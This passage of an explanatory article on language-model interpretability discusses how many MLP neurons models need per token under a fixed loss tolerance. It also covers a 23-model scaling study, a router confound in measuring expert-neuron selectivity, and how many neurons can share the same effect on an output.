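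The true minimum may be lower than 320, because the strongest activations aren't always the largest contributions. The average can also be small when the damage to a few tokens is serious. If all of the 0.058 came from one token in 20, the loss on those tokens would rise by 1.16, and the correct answer would have less than a third of its former probability. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, which suggests that the simple rule weakened the model's ability to reason.

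The number of neurons matters more than the percentage when judging the idea of one unit per concept. In a model with 40 such layers, 320 neurons per layer would make 12,800 for every token. It is hard to think of 12,800 separate concepts relevant to the next word of an ordinary sentence.

The experiment also left untouched the *shared expert*, a sub-network that processes every token, whatever the router chooses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when the shared expert is counted too. That implies the shared expert has about 500 neurons, all of them kept. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% of them had to be kept to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The finding still holds, but 12% is a fairer figure than 7.8% for the MLP layers as a whole.

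### The same test on 23 models

inneratom-ai's main contribution is to repeat the experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense and six are mixtures of experts. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the study fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and finds how many neurons each model has to keep.

In all four dense families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token still rises steeply:

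| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The range of model sizes explains much, but not all, of the difference between families. The largest Granite model needs about 60% more neurons per token than the largest OLMo model, though they have similar numbers of parameters. In the one comparison between Granite mixture-of-experts models, the larger model also needed more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers.

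These results deserve some caution because they come from a pseudonymous account's first LessWrong post, which was not peer reviewed and had no comments from other researchers when it appeared. The figures are at least consistent with each other, since 14,000 divided by 37.9% and 286,000 divided by 21.5% give totals that differ by a factor of 36, as the post reports. The models are public, so other people can check the measurements.

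The rule itself may account for some of the larger models' extra neurons. It allows the loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a smaller amount in larger models because their loss is lower. A model with a loss of 3.0 is allowed a rise of 0.087, but one with a loss of 2.0 is allowed only 0.058, so the larger model has to meet a stricter standard. Repeating the test with the same absolute rise in loss for every model would show how many of the extra neurons are due to the rule.

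Even if the rise is entirely real, it has more than one possible explanation. A larger model may recognise more things in each token, with one neuron for each, divide its concepts more finely, or use more neurons for the same concept. The post's data don't fully support its title, because needing 286,000 neurons on a token doesn't make any of them hard to interpret. Cammarata claims that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and inneratom-ai has planned a study of this claim but not yet published it.

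The post also describes a problem with measuring how selective expert neurons are. Their strongest firings fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already limited which tokens they receive. If an expert receives only punctuation, all its neurons will look like punctuation specialists. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

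### Many neurons with the same effect

One effect per neuron doesn't imply one neuron per effect. If we match every neuron with the concept it contributes, many neurons can have the same match. The score of a token $v$ is approximately a sum over all neurons,

$$\text{score}(v) \approx \sum_i a_i\,(w_i \cdot u_v) + \text{other terms}$$

where $u_v$ is the direction that raises the score of $v$. Nothing in this sum requires one large term. A hundred neurons that each add 0.05 have the same effect as one that adds 5.

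Training can lead to several terms rather than one for two reasons. First, a neuron has only one pair of input patterns, so it can recognise only some of the situations that call for "John". Other neurons have to cover the rest, and they may be in different layers because some situations take more processing to recognise. Second, several imprecise detectors can be more reliable together than any one alone, as long as they make different mistakes.

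Even a grammatical choice as narrow as making a verb agree with its subject ("the keys are", not "the keys is") involves many neurons. Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control it. That is far fewer than the 100,000 or more that larger models need on a token, because each token depends on grammar, topic, style and facts together. They also found small sets of neurons for individual steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state.

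A search for a single "John neuron" would therefore miss other neurons that contribute to the answer. A better procedure is to take a prompt where the model outputs "John", calculate $a_i\,(w_i \cdot u_v)$ for every neuron, and switch off the largest contributors in groups until the answer changes. The size of the smallest group that changes the answer roughly measures how many neurons it depends on.
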